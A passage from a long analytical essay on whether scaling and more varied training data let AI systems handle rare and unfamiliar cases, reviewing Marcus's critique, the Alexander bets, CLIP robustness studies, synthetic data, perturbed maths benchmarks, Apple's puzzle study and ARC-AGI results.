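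Tsimenidis wrote that exhaustive data are feasible only in worlds that are finite and relatively static, but he did not estimate how fast real environments change. A company can also keep recording and retrain its system. New things then cause trouble mainly until enough examples have accumulated and the system has been updated. An open world therefore keeps the missing mass above some minimum, but that minimum could be large or small depending on the task and how often the company updates the system.

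### Does a system have to see every kind?

The rates also treat every new kind as a certain failure. This is true of Hutter's table, but for other systems the error has two factors:

errors on new kinds = missing mass × share of those cases the system gets wrong

At a = 1.1, 18 per cent of cases are still of a new kind after a billion examples. A car that failed on all of them would be useless. If it failed on only one in a thousand of them, new kinds would cause errors in 0.018 per cent of cases. Getting the same thousandfold reduction from more data alone would take 10^33 times as much data. Better generalization can therefore reduce errors more than any amount of data a company could collect.

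The length of the tail depends partly on the system, because counting kinds requires deciding what the system can treat as the same. Hutter pointed out that most real inputs never repeat exactly. If every clip counts as its own kind, the missing mass is 100 per cent, but a few recordings are enough to cover "something large on the road" if that counts as a single kind. Feldman similarly writes that the groups in his theory depend on how the learning algorithm represents the data.

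A system does have to see every item of some kinds of knowledge, such as historical figures' birthdays, because nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that a model's accuracy on factual questions depended on how many training documents mentioned the people or things involved. The researchers estimated that the models of the time would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on questions about rarely mentioned ones. Letting a model look up documents reduced the problem.

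*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) reported something similar for models trained on images and text. Steady gains in accuracy on a concept took exponentially more examples of it, and accuracy was much lower on concepts that never appeared in training.

Arithmetic is the opposite case. Michaud and colleagues note that for large enough numbers, memorizing sums is much less efficient than learning to add, and a network that has learned to add doesn't need to have seen every sum. Most practical tasks fall somewhere between recalling birthdays and adding numbers.

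Learning general rules can greatly reduce the number of examples a network needs. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025), Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart studied an artificial language in which each label generates strings through several levels of rules. With three levels, ten labels, ten symbols at each level and ten rules for each symbol, each rule producing two symbols, there are 100 million possible strings. By a formula from earlier work, a deep network needs only about 10,000 examples to learn the rules and classify every string.

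Rules can have a long tail too. When the researchers made some rules much rarer than others, the classification error eventually fell as slowly as the error of Hutter's table. The network no longer needed examples of every string, but it still needed examples of the rare rules. When the task was instead to predict the next symbol, making some rules rarer did not change the overall rate of improvement. So how much a long tail slows learning depends on the task as well as the data.

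Marcus doesn't think a system must see every kind of case, since he wants it to follow general rules such as "don't run into big things". People face the same long tail as machines and have seen far fewer streets than a large fleet of cars. So the long tail is an objection to neural networks only if step 1 is true and networks fail on most new kinds of case.

The same goes for things that did not exist during training. A new delivery robot is dangerous to a car that must recognize delivery robots to avoid them, but much less so to one that stops for any solid object in its path.

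## The reply that more data, collected or generated, is enough

Many AI researchers expect data to produce general abilities. A car that can stop for any solid object, for example, doesn't need recordings of every robot on the market. These researchers argue that broad training makes formerly unusual cases ordinary, since data drawn from much of the internet already include police horses and overturned trucks. They also argue that varied data make memorizing so inefficient that a network does better to learn a general rule, which then covers cases nobody collected.

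### Why varied data might force a general solution

The pseudonymous writer Gwern made an influential case for this view in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, after OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 was more than ten times as large as any earlier neural network, and Gwern was surprised that greater size still brought benefits.

In a passage a reader quoted in a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Gwern uses arithmetic to explain why a larger network trained on more data might learn rules. A network can store thousands of sums in the space it would need to represent addition, so at first memorizing takes less space. But there are a million pairs of numbers with up to three digits and a trillion pairs with up to six, so the table of answers keeps growing while the procedure for adding stays the same size. Once the training text contains enough different sums, the simplest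 way to predict them all is to add. Gwern expects causal reasoning and other abilities to appear in the same way.

Redhardt and colleagues found something like this in their artificial tasks, where the general solution needed far fewer units than memorization. But the argument works only if the data rule out simpler solutions, such as recognizing a 3 by its colour. The important quantity is therefore variety, which may grow much more slowly than the number of examples.

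### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives a historical reason for the same optimism. The cost of computing falls exponentially, but most researchers work as if the amount available to them were fixed. If it were, the obvious way to improve a program would be to add human knowledge. But in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computing power becomes available, and general methods that can use it overtake hand-built ones. For example, most computer-chess researchers had tried to exploit human understanding of the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves.

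Marcus answers that Sutton's examples all come from closed domains. This answer is strongest for chess and Go, where a program can practise against itself. Speech recognition and computer vision, Sutton's other main examples, are closed only in that the list of possible answers is fixed. Nobody has rules that generate every voice or every photograph, so a program needs examples collected from the world. Sutton's history is therefore good evidence that computing power beats hand-built knowledge, but weaker evidence that enough data will be available.

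Sutton himself doesn't think more text is the answer. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he pointed out that language models depend heavily on what people have written, and said he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

### Old prompts on a newer model

Language is one of Marcus's examples of an open-ended domain, so language models are a more direct test of his argument. In 2020 he published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and later that year he and Davis published another list for GPT-3. In June 2022 Scott Alexander tried a sample from both lists on a newer version of GPT-3 and reported the results in *My Bet*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

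Given a prompt that added one trophy to two on a table, the newer model gave the total as three, where GPT-2 had given five. It also correctly placed the clothes from Marcus's dry-cleaning example at the dry cleaner's. Of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, it got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly Alexander marked. He gave it four and a half out of six on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. The half mark was for an answer in which a lawyer wears a bathing suit to court but knows it's inappropriate. Alexander also tried a similar example for each prompt, in case OpenAI had corrected the published ones by hand.

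He concluded that the failures Marcus finds usually disappear within a year or two, so they are poor evidence of a permanent limit. He added that Marcus might still be right that language models lack something important.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus replied that OpenAI had fixed some of the examples but none of the general problems, such as reasoning about physical objects or keeping track of who has what. Davis pointed out that Alexander had retested only prompts that the old model got wrong, so he could not have noticed any that the new model handled worse.

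Retesting only failures also exaggerates progress when a model's answers are partly random, as GPT-3's were. Suppose a model gets every question right half the time. If a critic asks the same model the questions it failed again, about half the answers will be right, although the model hasn't improved. When Davis ran the newer model on the full set of questions from the GPT-3 article, he found a much smaller gain. The newer model gave fewer absurd answers and some new correct ones, but it also made some new mistakes.

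The original questions were not a fair sample either. Marcus and Davis said they had designed them to be difficult, and they had dropped any that a game based on GPT-3 answered reasonably. So neither the failures nor the later fixes can measure how reliable a model is.

Marcus then offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, another Astral Codex Ten post, because he also expected them to succeed. He and Marcus disagreed about whether the failures would keep getting rarer until no important ones remained. GPT-2 had about 1 billion weights and GPT-3 about 100 billion. Alexander put the brain's equivalent at 100 trillion, an estimate he called irresponsible. He saw no reason to assume that a trend across two small models would stop before it reached human level.

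Alexander also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 per cent right, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-3. Since a young child has the same kind of brain as an adult, he thinks such mistakes don't show that a system lacks a separate ability to model the world. One child and a short list of questions can't establish much, but the result counts against treating each silly answer as proof that the ability is absent.

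Alexander gave a 40 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, would need no further paradigm shift. He gave a 66 per cent chance that it would descend from deep learning without anyone deliberately adding the symbolic methods Marcus favours. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus accepted bets on both, putting the chance that AI needs some paradigm shift at 90 per cent and the chance that it needs symbols at 80 per cent. These bets can't be settled until most people agree that AGI exists.

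Marcus also said he would admit he was wrong if a model just like GPT-3, only bigger, could watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters. This test is hard to apply now because later models differ from GPT-3 in training methods and tools as well as size.

### A three-year bet about pictures

Alexander bet a reader who called himself Vitor about whether image generators could combine things as instructed. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's generator in 2022, often drew all the right objects but arranged them in the most familiar way. If the prompt asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox.

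The bet was for $100 and covered five prompts. One described a library scene in the style of stained glass, where a woman has a raven perched on her shoulder and the bird is holding a key. On 1 June 2025 the best available generator would make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten was right in every detail. Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, looked back at how each generation had done:

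| Date | Generator | Prompts right (of 5) | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1 | Professional image evaluators |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Professional image evaluators |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern confirming the win |

Alexander claimed victory in September 2022, when he thought Imagen had gotten three prompts right, but he withdrew the claim after the evaluators disagreed. Vitor conceded in 2025.

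In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won, but not that AI had mastered combining the parts of a picture. Within a few minutes he had found new prompts that GPT-4o got wrong. One asked for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and GPT-4o failed it four times in a row. Marcus also suspected that the training data included the five prompts, which had been public since 2022, and perhaps specially made variations of them.

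Alexander answered that GPT-4o also succeeded on other prompts of about the same difficulty. Marcus himself had reported one such success, a nightclub scene in which a scientist holds a blue frisbee and a red basketball rests on the frisbee. So leaked prompts probably don't explain the whole improvement. But Alexander also reported that GPT-4o could not quite draw a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key.

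Davis's results are more informative than either man's favourite example. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, Davis (2025) repeated all 17 prompts from an earlier test, including those that ChatGPT had already got right, which avoids the bias he had criticized in 2022. ChatGPT had three attempts at each picture and received a description of its mistakes after each failure. It failed on 11 prompts in November 2024 and on 4 in July 2025. It still could not replace an aeroplane's wings with an eagle's, or draw a bicycle without wheels whose chain formed a proper loop. The improvement is too large to dismiss, although the test had only 17 prompts and they too had been public.

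Parts and their functions stayed difficult longer than objects and colours. A 2025 post on Language Log, a blog by linguists, gave the example of a GPT-5 picture of a possum with four of its five body-part labels wrong. In *What scaling does and doesn't buy you*, Marcus got similar errors from Google's Nano Banana after changing the details of an old prompt so that training on the original would not help.

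ChatGPT Images 2.0, which OpenAI released in April 2026, handled some of the old difficulties. Willison (2026) showed a picture it made of a horse riding an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. A horse riding an astronaut had been one of Marcus's test cases in 2022. But when Keleher, in *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can't Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, asked for a spider without its left front leg, the model removed a different leg. Marcus, in *ChatGPT's "powerful new image engine"*, asked for a tall tandem bicycle with a rack and panniers and found several parts misplaced or wrongly labelled, though he conceded that the average person couldn't draw it either.

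The counterexamples have become harder, as Alexander expected, but Marcus was right that they would still exist. In 2025 he predicted that they would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. A better test would be to fix a large set of prompts in advance, keep it secret and count each new model's failures.

Even that would not show that data had made the difference. In 2022 Alexander predicted that the problems would disappear in a model that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different", but GPT-4o had a different design. It builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes text, whereas DALL-E 2 started from random noise and gradually refined it. *A New Top Banana* (Toback, 2026) likewise credits the improvement in Images 2.0 to a design in which the model reasons about the picture before drawing it.

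### Effective robustness

Image classifiers give clearer evidence about the effect of training data, because researchers can change the training pictures and hold everything else fixed. Researchers can also better measure these classifiers' progress on unfamiliar data.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions. One condition used ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that other researchers had collected by repeating the procedure behind the original ImageNet test. People do about equally well on both sets, but most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 percentage points on the new one. Classifiers that do better on the old set also do better on the new one, in a very regular way. A higher score on unfamiliar pictures may therefore mean only that the classifier is better in general.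 Taori and colleagues correct for this:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy predicted from ordinary accuracy

A classifier's effective robustness is the difference between its accuracy on the new set and the accuracy predicted from its score on the old one. The prediction comes from a line fitted to the scores of ordinary classifiers. If a classifier with 76 per cent accuracy on the old set has a predicted score of 64 per cent on the new one but gets 70, its effective robustness is 6 percentage points. Another classifier may get 74 per cent on the new set, but if its predicted score was also 74, its effective robustness is zero.

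Most techniques for making classifiers more robust had no effect by this measure. Only training on larger and more varied collections helped with several kinds of natural shift, and the best classifiers trained this way gained only 1 or 2 points. One trained on 300 million pictures gained 1.1 points, while another trained on the same pictures fell slightly below the line. Taori and colleagues thought that closing the gap would probably require new algorithms.

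### What made CLIP robust

Less than a year later, OpenAI presented CLIP, which learned from 400 million pictures and their captions to match each picture with its text. To classify a new photograph, it compares the picture with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and chooses the closest. CLIP and a standard ImageNet classifier both scored 76.2 per cent on the ordinary ImageNet test. On ImageNetV2, CLIP scored 70.1 per cent and the standard classifier 64.3. On ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects photographed at odd angles against random backgrounds, CLIP scored 72.3 per cent and the standard classifier 32.6. On sketches, the scores were 60.2 and 25.2 per cent.

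These are the largest gains in this line of research, and they are directly relevant to Marcus's example of the tipped-over school bus. But CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested the possible causes separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022).

The size of the training set did not cause CLIP's robustness. If researchers train on a random fraction of the same collection, accuracy falls but effective robustness stays the same. To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on the pictures with their captions and another on the same pictures with ordinary category labels. The captions made no difference to robustness. They also took 15 million varied pictures from the web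 and replaced the captions with category names found in them. Training on these labels worked about as well as CLIP's method on the same pictures. The robustness came from the more varied source of the pictures. Captions helped indirectly, because they let OpenAI use varied pictures that nobody had sorted into categories. However, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question.

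This result gives some support to both sides of the argument about data. Ten times as many pictures from the same source leave the gap unchanged, as Marcus would expect, but pictures from a wider source narrow it, as his critics would expect.

But a wider source could narrow the gap simply by including more cases like those in the test. The web contains many sketches, so a sketch that is unusual for an ImageNet classifier may be ordinary for CLIP. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested a version of this explanation in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They removed every training picture that was closer to the test pictures than ImageNet's own training pictures were. Networks trained on the rest did not lose much accuracy and remained far more robust than ImageNet classifiers of the same ordinary accuracy. So CLIP's success did not depend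 on near-copies of the test pictures.

Removing the closest sketches leaves many others in the training data, so Mayilvahanan and several of the same researchers ran a stricter test in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, a 2025 conference paper. They sorted web images by style and trained CLIP models only on natural photographs. Much of the advantage on artistic images disappeared. They concluded that web-scale training had created an illusion of generalization to new styles.

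The two experiments are good evidence that broad training helps a network with unusual cases by including examples of them. They give much less support to the stronger claim that it teaches a network to handle styles it has never seen. A company that only wants its classifier to recognize sketches can ignore the difference, but it matters when a network encounters something that isn't yet on the web.

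### How accuracy rises with frequency

Broad collections cover common things far better than rare ones. Udandarao and colleagues measured the effect in their 2024 paper on "zero-shot" performance. They counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five training collections and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. Performance on a concept rose roughly in line with the logarithm of its frequency:

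accuracy ≈ a + b × log(number of training examples)

If going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of a concept adds 10 points of accuracy, the next 10 points take 10,000 pictures, and the 10 after that take 100,000. For the police horse with four clips, even the first tenfold increase may mean years of recording. The pattern held after the researchers allowed for how closely the training pictures resembled the test pictures. CLIP seems to need many examples of a concept, which fits with the finding that they don't have to be near-copies of the test pictures.

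The formula describes how well a network recognizes particular concepts, but such recognition matters less for a car that only has to avoid what is in front of it.

### Altering pictures

If rare cases are slow to collect, developers can try to make them. The simplest method is data augmentation. A program flips each picture, crops it in ten ways and sets it to five levels of brightness, which turns 1,000 photographs into 100,000. Nobody has to label the new pictures by hand, because a flipped photograph of a cat still shows a cat and can keep its original label.

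Augmentation helps less with language than with images, as Marcus remarked in 2018, because altering a sentence can change its meaning. Swapping "dog" and "man" in "the dog bit the man" changes who got hurt. A program that alters sentences therefore has to distinguish changes that preserve the meaning from those that don't, which is much of what a language model has to learn.

With pictures, too, augmentation helps mainly with the changes that the designer chose. Alcorn and colleagues' rotated views of 30 objects helped AlexNet mostly with those same objects. Taori and colleagues likewise found, in a larger study, that networks that coped well with artificial noise, blur or fog usually did no better than expected on natural changes. Networks trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to pixels were a partial exception. They were more consistent between neighbouring video frames,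 but on average they got fewer of the hardest frames right than the ordinary networks they were based on.

The odd-number experiment is a simple example of the difficulty. A designer who notices that the last digit never varies can quickly fix the training data by adding some odd numbers, but one who hasn't noticed will generate more even numbers. The roadside detector in *Dive into Deep Learning* failed in the same way, because the makers of the game engine had given every roadside the same texture.

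### Randomizing everything

One answer is to vary the simulated world so much that the network can't rely on any particular version of it. In the best-known demonstration, which OpenAI presented in 2019, a robot hand turned the faces of a Rubik's cube using a network trained entirely in simulation, for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. The training program varied the size of the cube, the friction of the fingers and many other properties, and widened the ranges whenever the network did well.

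No single way of moving the fingers works in all those simulated worlds. The network had a memory, so the best strategy was to observe how the cube responded and adjust. Adjusting this way made the network useful in the real world, which differed from every simulation. The hand also kept working in situations its designers had not simulated, such as when it wore a rubber glove or someone nudged the cube with a toy giraffe.

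The giraffe is a good example of widely varied training helping in a case nobody planned. But the network controlling the fingers only had to respond to a cube that had moved unexpectedly, which it had practised in many forms. It did not have to recognize a giraffe. The hand was also unreliable, solving the cube 60 per cent of the time when the scramble took 15 turns to undo and 20 per cent of the time for the hardest scrambles. Marcus criticized OpenAI's description of the result because a conventional algorithm, not the network, had worked out which faces to turn.

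Lake and Baroni's meta-learning network had a similar limit. It handled new word meanings but not longer commands. Training on wide variation can therefore teach a network to adapt, but the network may still adapt only to the kinds of variation its designer included.

### Text and tasks written by machines

Language models can now write training material, so a person no longer has to list every variation, but someone or something still has to know what the variations are. Suppose one street scene in 10,000 includes a police horse, and a perfectly accurate generator writes 10,000 scenes. There is about a 37 per cent chance that none of them includes a horse, in which case a second generator trained only on those scenes would never produce one. Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on one another's output lose rare cases first, a process they called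 model collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that developers can avoid the collapse by keeping the original data and adding the generated data to it. This preserves the police horses already in the collection but doesn't add things missing from it, such as robots.

Generated data are most useful when a program can check them. To train DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model write many solutions to mathematics and programming problems. A program checked the answers, and training made the successful methods more likely. In a version trained this way from the start, accuracy on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent without anyone supplying the successful lines of reasoning. As with self-play in Go, computing power produced new training data because there was a reliable way to tell good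 attempts from bad ones.

This extends Sutton's lesson beyond games, but only to tasks where a program can check the result. It is much harder to write a program that checks whether a driver handled a parade sensibly or whether advice to a grieving friend was kind. Developers can use another model as the judge, but it may have the same gaps as the model it judges.

DeepSeek tried to get round this by generating the tasks as well. For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, its researchers used models to build more than 1,800 small software environments, such as a trip planner with a database and a set of constraints, and programs to check the results. Training on these artificial tasks alone improved scores on three tests of software tool use that were not part of the training, while training only on programming and web search did not. This supports the view that training on varied tasks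 helps with new ones, and it fits Fang and colleagues' finding about pictures. But the tests also involved software tools with defined functions, so they shared much of their structure with the generated tasks.

Developers usually choose both the training tasks and the tests, so they control how much structure the two share. In a stricter experiment, one team would build the generator while another, with no knowledge of it, collected unusual cases from the world. If training on more kinds of generated tasks steadily reduced errors on the collected cases, Marcus's critics would have the evidence they need. If errors decreased only on cases that resembled something in the generator, developers would still need to think of the cases themselves.

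## Language models on altered and unfamiliar problems

Researchers would need a company willing to disclose its model's training data to run that stricter experiment. Otherwise, outsiders often can't tell whether a language model worked out an answer or learned it from its training text. Even full access to the text wouldn't settle this, because a translation of a problem, or a version with different names, can help as much as an exact copy.

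OpenAI's GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school word problems, has been on the web since 2021. In 2024 Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 similar problems and kept them private. Several models scored noticeably lower on these than on the originals, while the leading models did about equally well on both.

To get around this difficulty, researchers can alter a known problem and see whether a model still solves it, train a small model on data they control, or write new tasks and keep them private. Altering a problem shows whether a model depends on details that shouldn't matter, though the altered version may also be in the training text. With a small model, researchers know what is new to it, but the findings may not apply to large models. Private tasks test large models directly, but they become less novel once developers know what such tasks look like.

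### Changing the details of a problem

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. A model that has learned the method should do equally well on every version. Most of the more than 20 models tested did slightly worse on the new versions than on the originals. The drop ranged from 0.3 percentage points for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, to about 9 for a small Mistral model. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

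On a test of 100 problems, a model that averages 90 per cent will often score 3 points higher or lower by chance, so a drop in score must be much larger than that to suggest memorization.

Adding an irrelevant remark had a much bigger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five small kiwis. The larger o1-preview lost about 17 points on problems like this, and the worst-affected model lost about 65.

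Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't test people on these problems. In a French study from 1980, researchers told schoolchildren that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Most of the children calculated an answer from the two numbers. Textbook word problems rarely contain irrelevant numbers, and the models may have learned the same habit as the children of using every number given.

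*MATH-Perturb* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) used harder problems, from mathematics competitions. The researchers made small changes to 279 of them, and in one version the changes meant that the original method no longer worked. On that version, o1-mini scored about 16 points lower than on the originals, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13 points lower. Models sometimes used the original method without checking that it still applied. The changed problems were also harder, which probably explains part of the drop.

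Nezhurina and colleagues found in 2026 that later reasoning models handle such changes better, but still inconsistently. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a related finding from medicine by Gu and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that models stayed accurate on medical questions even when key inputs were missing, but became unstable after minor changes to the data. A model that answers correctly without the information a question depends on must be using some other clue, which may be missing in the next case.

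### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used puzzles that they could make harder step by step without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, they added discs. The other puzzles were Checker Jumping, in which red and blue counters swap sides along a row; River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross in a small boat, with limits on who may be left together; and Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks. A program checked every move.

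The researchers compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better. The reasoning models did better on harder ones, but beyond a certain puzzle size both kinds scored zero. As they approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they were well short of their length limit. Marcus reported that on the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got less than 80 per cent right with seven discs and almost nothing right with eight.

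Marcus saw this as the same weakness he had described in 1998. He warned that a model's success with four discs can wrongly persuade people that it has found a general solution. He also thought it embarrassing that models failed at this puzzle, when Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, had solved it with a program in 1957 and code for it is widely available online.

But all that code makes the Tower of Hanoi an odd example of an unfamiliar problem. Mirzadeh told Marcus that the models did no better when the researchers gave them the algorithm, so that they only had to follow the steps. So at least part of the difficulty was carrying out a long procedure rather than recognizing what an unusual situation requires.

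The River Crossing results are better evidence of how models handle unfamiliar problems. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but it went wrong after about four moves in River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. The researchers suggested that versions with more than two pairs may be scarce on the web. But River Crossing also requires more thought per move, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training data.

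The most widely shared reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, claimed that the models had run out of space to write their answers and that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus dismissed it as an error-ridden, AI-generated joke, but the reply's two main claims can still be checked.

Each extra disc doubles the length of the solution. If writing one move takes about 10 tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write), an eight-disc solution takes about 2,600 tokens, and a 13-disc solution exceeds the 64,000 that Apple allowed. The limit could explain failures with the tallest towers but not with eight discs.

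Occasional slips don't explain the collapse either. Seven discs take 127 moves, and eight take about twice as many. A model that solves seven discs 80 per cent of the time should therefore solve eight about 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8) if it slips at the same rate. A fall to almost zero means that the model's behaviour changed. Critics pointed to answers in which a model stopped listing moves and described the pattern instead, which Apple's program would count as a failure.

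The claim about River Crossing is correct. A boat that holds three people can't get more than five pairs across, yet Apple's test included larger groups. The results for those groups are invalid, but Claude was already failing with three pairs.

The reply also reported that models could write a short program to solve a tower of 15 discs. In the comments under Marcus's article, one reader said that Gemini 2.5 Flash had solved eight discs and supplied code, and another said that a model had solved nine, though not at busy times of day. One success is compatible with a high failure rate, and writing a working program is a different test from solving the puzzle directly. A business mainly cares whether the model and its tools get the job done, but a researcher who wants to know what the network itself has learned has to take the tools away.

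Some newer systems still struggle with the Tower of Hanoi. Marcus describes a 2026 Tufts University study of models that use images and instructions to control a robot. The best model completed a three-block version of the puzzle 34 per cent of the time, and neither of the two models tested on a four-block version could complete it.

### Small models with known training data

The 2025 paper *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, by Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University, examines whether language models that write out intermediate steps have learned to reason or only to reproduce steps like those in their training data. Zhao's team trained small models from scratch so they wouldn't have to guess what was in the training data.

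The tasks were operations on short strings of letters. One rule replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so LAMB becomes YNZO. Another shifts the letters to the right, moving those at the end to the front, so a shift of one place turns LAMB into BLAM. Each task applied two rules in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string before the final one.

On new strings with a familiar task, the models were perfect. The researchers then changed one thing at a time:

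- **Task.** After training on three of the four possible pairs of rules, the models got almost nothing right on the fourth, although they had practised both rules.
- **Length.** Models that had trained only on four-letter strings failed on shorter and longer ones, and often produced four letters anyway. They also had trouble when a task had more or fewer steps than in training.
- **Format.** Inserting, deleting or replacing symbols in the prompt lowered accuracy, and insertions did the most damage.

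The written steps were sometimes misleading. Replacing letters and then moving them gives the same result as moving them and then replacing them. A model that had practised one order could therefore give the right answer to a task in the other order while writing the wrong intermediate string. In other cases the steps looked right but the answer was wrong.

A few examples of a new task quickly restored accuracy. Zhao and colleagues thought this widened the training distribution slightly but fell well short of general reasoning. Their view is close to the third step of Marcus's argument.

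It's doubtful how much this tells us about large models. Four pairs of rules are easy to memorize, so these models could do well in training without learning the rules separately. Redhardt and colleagues found that networks combined familiar parts better as the number of training tasks grew, and a large language model has trained on far more than four. Zhao's models also learned by imitating correct solutions, whereas companies now let models try their own solutions and reward the ones that work. Some small models do generalize to much longer tasks, as in the 2025 experiments on tracking a series of actions. But Zhao and colleagues did show that writing out steps doesn't by itself make a network generalize, so a tidy explanation from a model is weak evidence that it has learned the method.

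Bhatia (2026) describes a similar failure in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*. The 15-puzzle is a grid of numbered tiles with one empty square, and the player slides the tiles into order. Bhatia trained a small language model on solutions to a million randomly scrambled boards, each written as the starting board followed by the moves. The model then solved 99.9 per cent of new random boards. Memorizing can't explain this, because the puzzle has more than 10 trillion arrangements. But when Bhatia gave the model a board one move from the solution, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It did the same with a board that was already solved, and it gave its first mistakes a probability of over 97 per cent.

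A random scramble is almost never easy. Only about one board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training boards would most likely include none. Such boards are still in the support of the training distribution, because the random generator can produce every solvable arrangement. In one sense the model had practised the easy case, since every training solution passes through a board one move from the end. But it had never received such a board as a starting position, and what it had learned about finishing a solution did not transfer to starting there.

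This is a fair test of the kind Marcus's argument needs. Before the model plays, the boards are sorted by the number of moves needed to solve them, and people would rank their difficulty very differently.

### ARC: from grids to games

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet designed a test in which knowing earlier answers would help little. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "fill every closed shape with yellow", and apply it to a new grid. Each task has its own rule, and ARC Prize, the organization that now runs the test, keeps some tasks off the web. It calls the original version ARC-AGI-1.

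GPT-3 scored zero on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only about 5 per cent in 2024. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with far more computing. OpenAI had trained it on many of the public practice tasks, so the format was familiar, though the hidden tasks were new. Scores fell back to a few per cent on ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025 with harder rules. According to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had passed 90 per cent on both versions by July 2026.

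ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the earlier grid puzzles with small games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, explain that at each turn a model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions. Nobody tells it the rules, the goal or which squares belong together, so it has to experiment. The score compares how many actions the model takes on each level with how many people take when playing for the first time. A score of 100 per cent means the model finished every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. A model that takes more actions than the baseline gets less credit, so a score of 8 per cent doesn't mean it solved 8 per cent of the games.

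People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3, but in March the best model scored about 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent for OpenAI's newest model.

### Why Astra has two scores

The two results come from different harnesses, the software that passes the state of the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that earlier work remains usable.

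ARC Prize ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

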